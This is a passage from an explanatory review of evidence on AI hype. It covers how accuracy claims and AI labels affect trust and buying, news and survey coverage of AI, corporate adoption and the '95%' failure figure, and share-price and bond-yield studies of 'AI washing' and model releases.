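That reversal rests on small differences. In the case where mistakes mattered most, the eight models, all now old, scored between 0.379 and 0.392. By a rough reading of the formula, people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 and about 61% confident in Alpaca 7B, the small model that scored best in this case, on the questions each got wrong. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score under this formula. The result shows that people would have been no better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes than a small model's, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have done more harm.

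Later work supports the broader point that people misjudge where AI helps. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Its authors let participants choose whether to use a chatbot for tasks as easy as naming an Olympic medallist, and people used it more often than a separate group's stated preferences suggested. (Software developers have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed too, as a later section on field trials explains.)

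The wording of a message can affect beliefs about a model's nature as well as its skills. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages modelled on those in the media and asked people about 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Presenting the models as companions changed which capacities people thought the models had.

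### When the claim is a percentage

AI companies often advertise a score, so the most relevant experiments vary the score people see. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach gave people different figures for a model's accuracy on test data, then let them see how it did in practice. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on what people observed.

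In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared how a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and the confidence it reports in its predictions affect whether people follow it. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than reported confidence, especially once people had watched the model work. An advertised accuracy figure can therefore affect how people treat a system, though their experience with it also matters.

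*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's stated accuracy, but that better understanding did not necessarily help them decide when to rely on the system.

These experiments come closest to testing the effect of an inflated score, but they measured whether people took a model's advice. None tested whether a company's benchmark claim persuades customers to pay for its product.

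### Labels that put buyers off

Experiments often find that mentioning AI makes people less willing to buy a product. Mesut Cicek and two colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American adults for *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). In one experiment, participants read the same description of a smart television, but only one group's version included the words "artificial intelligence." People in that group were less likely to say they would buy the television. Cicek's team found the same pattern in eight categories of products and services, and the effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services.

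*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to the alternative (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If willingness to accept a service follows a bell curve and half of customers would accept it from a person, this difference means that about 42% would accept it from AI.

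Results varied widely around this average. A new experiment of this kind could plausibly find a *d* anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. In the same example, that would mean 12% to 78% of customers would accept the AI service. Robots got the worst reactions, and people were more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. The aversion has shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years.

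Aversion to AI also depends on the alternative. About four-fifths of the results compared AI with a human expert, and those averaged −0.27. When the alternative was a person without expertise, there was no aversion on average. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence that people prefer an expert to a machine. It is weaker evidence of whether they would prefer a television without AI to the same television with it.

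*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with real purchases, run with a large car-sales website in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups, six of which saw different versions of a customer-review summary. The average car cost about $62,000.

When summaries of a car's strengths and weaknesses carried the label "AI-Generated", users made 2,164 requests to speak to a dealer, compared with 1,752 when the summaries had no label. But they bought 38 cars, compared with 70. Each group had about 22,000 users, and a difference in sales that large would rarely arise by chance, although few cars were sold in either group. When the summaries listed only strengths, the AI label made almost no difference to sales (87 cars with it and 85 without).

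Choi and colleagues think that people trusted the AI-labeled summaries more because they assumed the software had read many reviews. In their view, this trust made the listed strengths more persuasive when people were deciding whether to ask about a car, and the weaknesses harder to ignore when they were deciding whether to buy it. The researchers did not measure trust directly, but the explanation fits their finding that both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews. If they are right, the label reduced the dealers' sales because buyers believed the AI. The label was on the summary, so the experiment can't show whether people want AI in the car.

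### Are people who know less about AI keener to use it?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which generally found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. Most people assume the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

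In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). On average, students who got ten more test questions right rated their intended use about half a point lower. Another study compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with less AI expertise were more receptive to AI products. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and life expectancy.

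In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they rated it as *less* capable and feared it more. Believing hype about what AI can do therefore doesn't explain their keenness. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

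The researchers suggest that companies could target less knowledgeable customers and emphasise the magic of AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research, warns that this may also lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. That is plausible, but the study of 1,000 people suggests that awe can make AI appealing even to people with a low opinion of its abilities. The studies also do not show that teaching people about AI would put them off, because the researchers measured what people already knew and did not randomly assign some of them to be taught.

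### Expecting, liking and paying

People don't always buy the product they expect to work best, so the findings on belief and buying don't necessarily conflict. A customer may think that a blood pressure monitor with AI is more accurate but still choose one without it because she worries about her privacy or doesn't want to pay for features she won't use.

In the experiments published since 2020 that the meta-analysis covered, people judged AI to be about as competent as the alternative (average *d* = 0.02), but they liked it less (−0.17) and were less inclined to choose or use it (−0.19). Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not whether they took its advice. In another, people thought a system was more competent when it was labeled "AI" instead of "computer", but in some settings they also thought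 it was less fair and trusted it less.

High expectations can also backfire after a purchase. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which players saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before trying it. Good ratings made players like an enjoyable game more but made a poor one seem even worse. This disappointment could break the loop when customers can tell that a product is bad, but it is less likely to when they can't easily tell whether the software helped, as with the word puzzles.

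There is fairly good evidence that claims about AI can raise expectations, but much weaker evidence that higher expectations lead consumers to buy. Investors may respond differently, since they can profit from a product they would never use themselves.

### Online volunteers and imaginary purchases

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to care about their choices. Only 12% of the 440 results in the meta-analysis came from studies in which participants' choices had real consequences for them, and only 5% came from field settings.

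Online participants also read carelessly. Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people for their first experiment and excluded 114, mostly because they could not answer basic questions about the instructions. Tully's students took part in a laboratory, and 42% of them still failed a question that only checked whether they were reading. Real customers skim descriptions too, so removing careless readers may make a claim look more persuasive than it would be in a shop. But customers spending their own money can also read reviews, ask friends or return the product, which most of these experiments did not allow.

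In the car-sales experiment, the AI label on balanced summaries increased enquiries by about a quarter but cut sales by almost half. Measuring only interest can therefore mislead researchers about a label's effect on sales.

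## What surveys and news coverage show about expectations

Outside experiments, companies, commentators and journalists choose which claims people read about AI, and many of those claims are warnings.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces how ChatGPT became famous, using the websites of six chatbot companies, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Four themes recur. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, and ChatGPT's early start page invited people to "Ask me anything", although the program could not yet look anything up and often got facts wrong. Journalists and users focused on uncanny behaviour, such as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a Times columnist to leave his wife. The press described competition between companies as a battle. Well-known figures predicted either catastrophe or salvation.

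The battle theme came more from the newspaper than from the executives. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the Times that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. However, Bareis picked the 86 articles by hand from 866 search results and interprets them without counting how often each theme appears. Bareis also treats warnings of human extinction as part of the hype without testing them against the evidence.

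### Who journalists quote

In a 2018 study, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues analysed eight months of AI stories in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

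The share was higher in the New York Times in early 2024, when 67% of the people it quoted on AI worked in commercial technology. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports this figure without giving the number of articles analyzed. Barakat works for a firm critical of the industry's influence.

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Excluding journalists, business people supplied about 36%, close to the British figure. Company announcements may still have prompted some of the articles in which journalists supplied the interpretation.

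Counts of whose voices appear in news coverage of AI depend heavily on method. When Zai and colleagues used software, politicians came first with 33% of the voices, compared with 3% when human coders did the counting. The software counted people whom an article described as doing something, even if they offered no view on AI.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal published in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI discussed, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. The choice of sources may not have caused the difference, since a reporter covering a launch will naturally call the company, and one investigating bias will call its critics. Some articles that cited only interested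 parties still stressed costs, including 38% of those in the New York Times and 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal.

### How often articles mention limits

Of those 208 articles, 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings and 57% said that some AI worked well. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grand language about it, and most articles contained neither. The grand language was often only a sentence or two from someone with a stake in the product. These findings give little support to the view that leading newspapers simply pass on hype, at least in a year when interest in AI had dipped.

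Business readers may see a more optimistic picture. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) classified 498 Danish articles from 2025 by their headlines and subheadings, and judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Only 11% of trade press articles were negative, compared with 34% in national news media. Just 27 of the 498 articles were mainly about companies that made little or no use of AI, although 58% of Danish companies did not use it, according to official European figures cited in the paper. News favours companies that are doing something, but a manager who relied on this coverage could easily think her firm was unusually slow to adopt AI.

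News coverage can raise expectations of AI without praising it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study which found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. A buyer could conclude from such coverage that she has to adopt AI, whether or not it works well.

### Exaggeration before the news

Journalists often get the blame for exaggeration that began in a press release. The best evidence comes from health research, where each release can be checked against the scientific paper behind it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 British universities, and 668 related news stories, with the original papers. The study counted a statement as exaggerated if it was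 stronger than the paper's, for example if it said that wine causes cancer when the paper reported only a link. Depending on the type of claim, 33% to 40% of the releases contained exaggeration.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories in each study that exaggerated.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
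|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Human benefit claimed from animal research | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The second and third rows barely changed, but the pattern for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect a problem with their measure, because a press officer who sensibly warned readers not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating if the paper hadn't included that warning.

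Exaggeration did not clearly bring more coverage. In the second study, 57% of releases that overstated a cause got into the news, compared with 56% of those that didn't. In a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite, however, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 releases, some of which were edited to match the evidence or to include a caveat. News headlines became slightly more accurate, and the careful releases lost no coverage. If this is also true of AI, press officers gain little by exaggerating, and this part of the loop is weaker than critics suppose.

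Companies often launch AI products without publishing a scientific paper that journalists could check, and the papers that do exist can also overstate their results. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviewed 62 cancer studies and found no plan, published or unpublished, for any of them, so readers could not tell which analyses the researchers had intended from the start. The most common inconsistency was that the results included an unplanned analysis.

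### Powerful, good or reliable

The American public expects less benefit from AI than experts do. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, and it published the comparison in April 2025. Pew found that 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On some questions the public also expected AI to do less. Only 33% of the public thought it would reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences, whose careers depend on the field, so they are not a neutral group.

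More recent polls are no more positive. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Results can vary with the wording of a question, but Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

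People who fear that AI threatens human survival presumably think it is powerful or soon will be, but they may still expect a chatbot to get their tax return wrong. None of these polls compared people's views of how well a particular product works with test results, so they can't show whether public expectations match actual performance.

Surveys that test people's knowledge of AI find underestimates as well as overestimates. When Pew asked Americans in December 2022 to identify which everyday technologies use AI, only 30% got all six examples right, and about half didn't recognize that email spam filters use it. In a 2025 survey for the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, 45% thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, because chatbots can now search the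 web, but someone who believes it will probably trust ChatGPT's facts too much and underrate its ability to solve a new problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asks different groups the same questions about AI's future, and has found that experts predict much faster progress than the public does.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage of AI puts unusual weight on caution, though much of the difference from other regions shrank once the researchers adjusted for tone, and North American news is more negative in general. Ipsos found North Americans among the more nervous about AI. The coverage may have made readers nervous, but editors may also print what their readers already worry about, or editors and readers may both be reacting to the same layoffs and chatbots. A poll that doesn't record what people read can't separate these explanations. Researchers would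 have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign what they read, as in the experiments on product descriptions.

### What organisations ask before they buy

Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary by source. In Denmark, the official figure for 2025 was 42% of companies, while the business association Dansk Erhverv reported 70% of its own members. *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist* (Randall, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Daniel Research Group that 18.4% of US businesses would use AI to produce goods or services in 2026. These surveys cover different firms and define use differently, so salespeople can choose a figure that makes a customer feel left behind.

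Fear of falling behind does seem to influence spending. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that this risk leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value, as van Lente's theory of promises predicts. IBM, which sells AI and consulting, paid for the survey. In the same survey, only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return. That result could hurt IBM's AI sales, but it could also help IBM sell consulting to companies that are struggling.

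Hospitals provide better evidence on whether buyers test what they buy. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, in which 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias. About four in ten had therefore not checked accuracy on their own data, even though a wrong prediction could harm a patient.

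Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process, which should leave records of what buyers asked for. Coyne advises public agencies to ask for independent evaluations and reports from similar clients, and to run their own tests before committing. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence on how many agencies follow it.

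Managers may also find it hard to admit that a purchase has failed. The software consultant Nikhil Suresh describes a group of executives who announced a hundredfold rise in productivity that had not happened. Their customers were claiming the same gains, and doubting them would have meant calling those customers liars. Suresh's firm also showed clients an AI add-on for a database and explained that it would not meet their needs. Clients who had been lukewarm about the database then wanted to buy the add-on immediately.

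Doctorow (2026), in *企業のAI導入が「必ず成果を上げる」のはなぜか*, the Japanese version of his column "Why businesses lie about AI", retells these stories with approval. The stories make the pressure on managers easy to understand, but the people in them are anonymous and a consultant's clients may not be typical. Suresh also says he saw no successful corporate AI project in 18 months, but this doesn't establish the failure rate elsewhere.

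### Where the 95% came from

In August 2025 Fortune published an article headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. They had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their main figures were:

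| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | AI tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% consists of every organisation that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool, including the 80% that had never piloted one. Of the organisations that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded (5% out of 20%), compared with four out of five of those that piloted general chatbots. The report's figures therefore contradict the headline, though Challapally and colleagues encouraged the mistake by switching between "organizations" and "pilots".

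The report counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives described a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money or was still on trial could easily fall short of that standard. Yet the report opens by claiming that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return".

The sample is also too small for such a precise figure. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three had succeeded, the true rate among similar organisations could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%, and even that range assumes the 52 were picked at random, which they weren't. Challapally and colleagues called their figures only "directionally accurate" and noted that they came from interviews, not company accounts.

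"The GenAI Divide" blamed the failures largely on tools that don't remember or learn from feedback, and recommended agents that do. NANDA, the MIT group behind the report, had an interest in this diagnosis because it works on something close to those agents. Most people who repeated the number mentioned MIT but left out this interest and the report's definition of success. Sceptics of AI accepted a striking figure from a famous university as readily as buyers accept a high benchmark score.

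The chief executives IBM surveyed also put the success rate at 25%, but they judged projects against expected returns, so the exact match is likely a coincidence. Both surveys suggest that a more modest version of the claim is probably right: most corporate AI projects up to early 2025 disappointed the people who paid for them.

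## Market data on whether money follows AI claims

Investors bid up the shares of companies that talk about AI, but in the most complete study of American companies, the gain is about 0.2% of the share price and has turned into a loss a year later. Share prices also react to wars, elections and interest rates, so researchers have to separate the effect of an AI claim from the effects of other events that week.

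### How an event study works

To measure how share prices respond to AI announcements, researchers usually use an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the abnormal return. Suppose a supermarket's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the whole market. On the day its chief executive announces an AI plan, the market rises 1%, so the expected return is 1.2%. The shares actually rise 3%, so the abnormal return is 1.8%. If the abnormal returns on the next two days are −0.5% and 0.2%, the cumulative abnormal return over the three days is 1.5%.

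A single result like this means little if the supermarket's shares often beat or miss their expected return by 2% for no obvious reason, because a 1.8% difference is then ordinary. Averaging over 400 unrelated announcements would cut the typical error to 0.1% (2% divided by the square root of 400), and an average gain of 0.3% would be hard to explain by luck. Even so, *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) warns that the method doesn't show whether the event caused the abnormal return. Chief executives often talk about AI on the same call in which they announce their profits, so the profit news may have moved the share price.

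### AI talk and AI staff

Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025) is the fullest comparison of what companies say about AI with what they do. It covers 721 American companies outside the technology industry, all of which mentioned AI at least once between 2016 and mid-2024.

"Talk" comes from the prepared remarks that managers read on quarterly earnings calls. For each year, software finds the 100 terms that managers use in the ways most similar to "AI", so the list changes with the jargon. ChatGPT then reads the passages containing those terms and keeps the ones about AI that the company is developing itself with skilled staff. "Walk" is the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions, taken from employees' résumés, contain AI terms.

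Companies that talk more about AI also employ more AI staff, largely because big, well-funded companies do both. But when a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not hire more AI staff over the next two years. Before 2019, talk had predicted hiring. Hiring predicted AI patents but talk didn't, which suggests that the résumé data used to track hiring measure something real.

In the newest version, a conference poster, Li counts 246 washing incidents, in which a company described plans for AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. At most about a third of the companies had such an incident. The count stops in mid-2022 because Li needs two years of later data, so it leaves out the surge in AI talk after ChatGPT. It may also include honest companies that dropped a plan or retrained staff who never updated their résumés.

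The poster gives these abnormal returns for a company one standard deviation above average on each measure:

| | Three days around the call | Within about a year |
|---|---|---|
| More AI talk | +0.2% | −1.9% |
| More AI staff | no clear effect | +9.3% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the extra talk would add $20 million in three days, but a year later the company would be worth $190 million less than expected. The extra staff would be associated with a gain of $930 million.

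The early gain from talk is more certain than the later loss. In Li's July 2025 version, which measured talk about current projects instead of future plans, the gain lasted about a year, and only companies that talked without hiring lost value. That version also uses the four quarters after the call to label talk as empty. A company whose sales collapse will stop hiring and lose value in that time whether or not it exaggerated. Similarly, a company with good prospects can afford AI specialists, so the 9.3% may partly reflect those prospects.

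The timing of AI talk is better evidence of a motive. On calls held within a week of a planned sale of new shares, companies talked much more about AI without hiring more AI staff, as Stein's model of short-sighted managers would predict. Investors also rewarded the talk about seven times as much as usual, which would be roughly 1.4%. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain, but AI staffing hardly differed between the two groups.

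Funds that specialize in AI companies were less swayed by AI claims than other investors were. They were more likely to hold shares in companies with more AI staff. They were also slightly drawn to companies that talked about AI, but not if those companies failed to hire AI staff.

### Technical detail and buzzwords

Investors may also respond differently to technical language than to mentions of AI. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, measured how closely the language of earnings calls at 4,589 companies resembled that of leading computer science papers. A one-standard-deviation rise in this resemblance was associated with an abnormal return of 0.24% the next day, which faded within two or three months. Repeating "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" made no significant difference to a company's valuation.

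This counts against the idea that investors pay for any mention of AI, though managers could also learn to imitate the language of research papers. Companies with more research-like talk increased their investment in buildings and equipment for about a year, but Soto found no significant gain in their productivity.

### Who noticed in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a larger early gain and a larger fall among about 2,300 Chinese companies outside finance and software. They counted AI terms in company reports and presentations from 2018 to mid-2025, and used an AI model to score the slides for exaggeration. Slides with a chart of accuracy figures or a description of the algorithm scored low, and slides with a stock image beside grand text scored high. They measured real investment by combining patents, spending on software and data, and researchers' pay.

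Wen and Guo flagged a company for AI washing if its talk about AI was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. They flagged 12.4% of their observations and present this as a sign that AI washing is common. But if talk and investment were unrelated, the same rule would flag about 15% of observations (0.3 × 0.5), so the 12.4% figure is almost useless for estimating how many companies exaggerate.

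The price results are more informative. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI talk was associated with a gain of about 1.2% in the week around an earnings announcement. Among flagged companies, the same rise was associated with a loss of about 7% over 180 days. This flag also relies on hindsight, so companies that ran into trouble for other reasons could account for some of the loss.

Long-term investors, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, reduced their holdings in the flagged companies that talked most about AI. Short-term investors bought more. Wen and Guo say the long-term investors learned the truth by visiting the companies, and that their selling led to analyst downgrades and then to selling by small investors. They give no figures for either step.

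They also report that between 2017 and 2021 the flagged companies talked more than their rivals about blockchain and the metaverse, with no sign of real business in either. If so, some companies moved from one fashionable technology to the next and could still attract investors, as the last link of the loop requires.

A third study, *Speculation in the Age of AI*, ranks companies by the gap between their talk and their actions and finds that investors overvalue companies that engage in AI washing for about nine months. All three studies find that empty talk can raise a share price temporarily, but none checked whether a company's AI worked as described.

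### Bond yields and new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on the success of any AI company. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it is repaid. The yield falls when investors bid up the bond's price.

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

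To test whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. Few of the random sets produced such large falls within 15 trading days of the chosen dates. With 30 days on either side, the result was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of bonds tested. The windows also overlap, since 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025.

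Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. They did not change significantly around the other 13. The usual theory predicts that yields would instead rise if investors had started to expect faster growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so that belief should push yields up too.

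In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in annual growth, which is implausibly large.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations for the fall in yields. AI might enrich shareholders while leaving the people who buy bonds worse off. Wealthy shareholders might also save much of their gains, partly in bonds. Or faster growth might make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default showed little sign of this. Only some of these explanations are compatible with faster growth, so the fall in yields can't show whether investors expected it. The S&P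 500 and Nvidia's share price had no clear pattern around the same releases.

The result also depends on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. Together, the releases had almost no effect. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it. Alternatively, the release dates may have coincided with other news.

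### Do investors react to benchmark scores?

No sound study has yet separated the effect of a benchmark score on share prices from the effect of the product launch it came with. A launch combines test results, pricing, new features and publicity, any of which can move a share price.

In the closest available test, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how bond yields responded to models with higher and lower scores on LMArena's leaderboard. But with only 47 models, he could easily have missed a modest effect, and bond yields are an indirect way to detect one.

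*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares how shares performed over the three days around releases from AI developers. The shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1% around 29 releases from leading developers, and by about 0.3% around 36 releases from other developers. Investors may have been responding to the leading developers' better scores, but those developers also have more customers and get more press coverage.

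A better test would use days when a score changed and the product did not, such as the day OpenAI announced that SWE-Bench Pro contained broken tasks. If investors had relied on those scores, shares in the companies that advertised them should have moved. But many AI developers were privately owned for most of this period, so researchers would have to look at shares in their investors and suppliers.

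### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025, a real advance in AI caused AI shares to fall. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Users paid $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1-preview.

DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for GPT-4 were about $79 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that market commentators attributed part of the sell-off to these cost claims. If good models needed far less computing, companies might buy fewer chips.

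The timing suggests that publicity mattered. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but chip shares fell mainly between 24 and 27 January, when Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Outside analyses of the model had also appeared by then, so investors may have been waiting for evidence instead of following the headlines.

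Taboga compares this with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 was also close to the best model available, but Moonshot charged much more for it than DeepSeek had for R1.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
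| Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival | not listed | −35.1% |

Both models had strong benchmark scores, but Nvidia's shares fell much further after the one that seemed to make chips less necessary. After Kimi K3, shares in Chinese companies with competing models fell the most. These are raw price changes, and both periods were during earnings season. The second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

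The fear about chips proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. People used far more AI because models became cheaper. Analysts also later questioned DeepSeek's cost figures, so investors may have overreacted to an exaggerated claim about cost, while the claims about the model's ability were largely accurate.

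News about AI can also hurt the share prices of companies outside the industry. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of announcements in early 2026, found that shares fell most sharply at companies whose revenue AI agents most directly threatened. Other companies' shares reacted much less, which suggests that investors considered what each business did.

### A shoe company turns to AI

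Shares in Allbirds, a struggling company known for its wool shoes, surged in 2026 after it announced a turn to AI. The company had little or no record in AI for investors to judge.

The dot-com boom is the obvious precedent. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar whether a company did a lot of business on the internet or almost none. It did not reverse soon afterwards, but this was before the crash of 2000.

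That is hundreds of times larger than Li's 0.2%. Li measured ordinary remarks by established companies, whereas a new name or line of business can change how investors see the whole company. Small companies' shares can also jump when a few thousand enthusiasts buy them, and some of those buyers may not believe in the plan but expect to sell soon at a higher price.

The Allbirds case shows that a turn to AI can still produce a dot-com style jump in a company's share price, but not how often this happens. News outlets have little reason to cover a company that announces an AI strategy and whose share price doesn't move. Cooper and his colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the name changes before checking the prices. A similar study of every company that has turned to AI would be far more useful than another striking example.

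### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In early October 2026, the share who held more technology stocks than their reference index exceeded the share who held fewer by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020. But the managers were split on whether there would be an AI bubble in 2027, with about 45% expecting one and 42% not, according to JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026).

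Prices then fell sharply. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. The main index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly lower than a month earlier.

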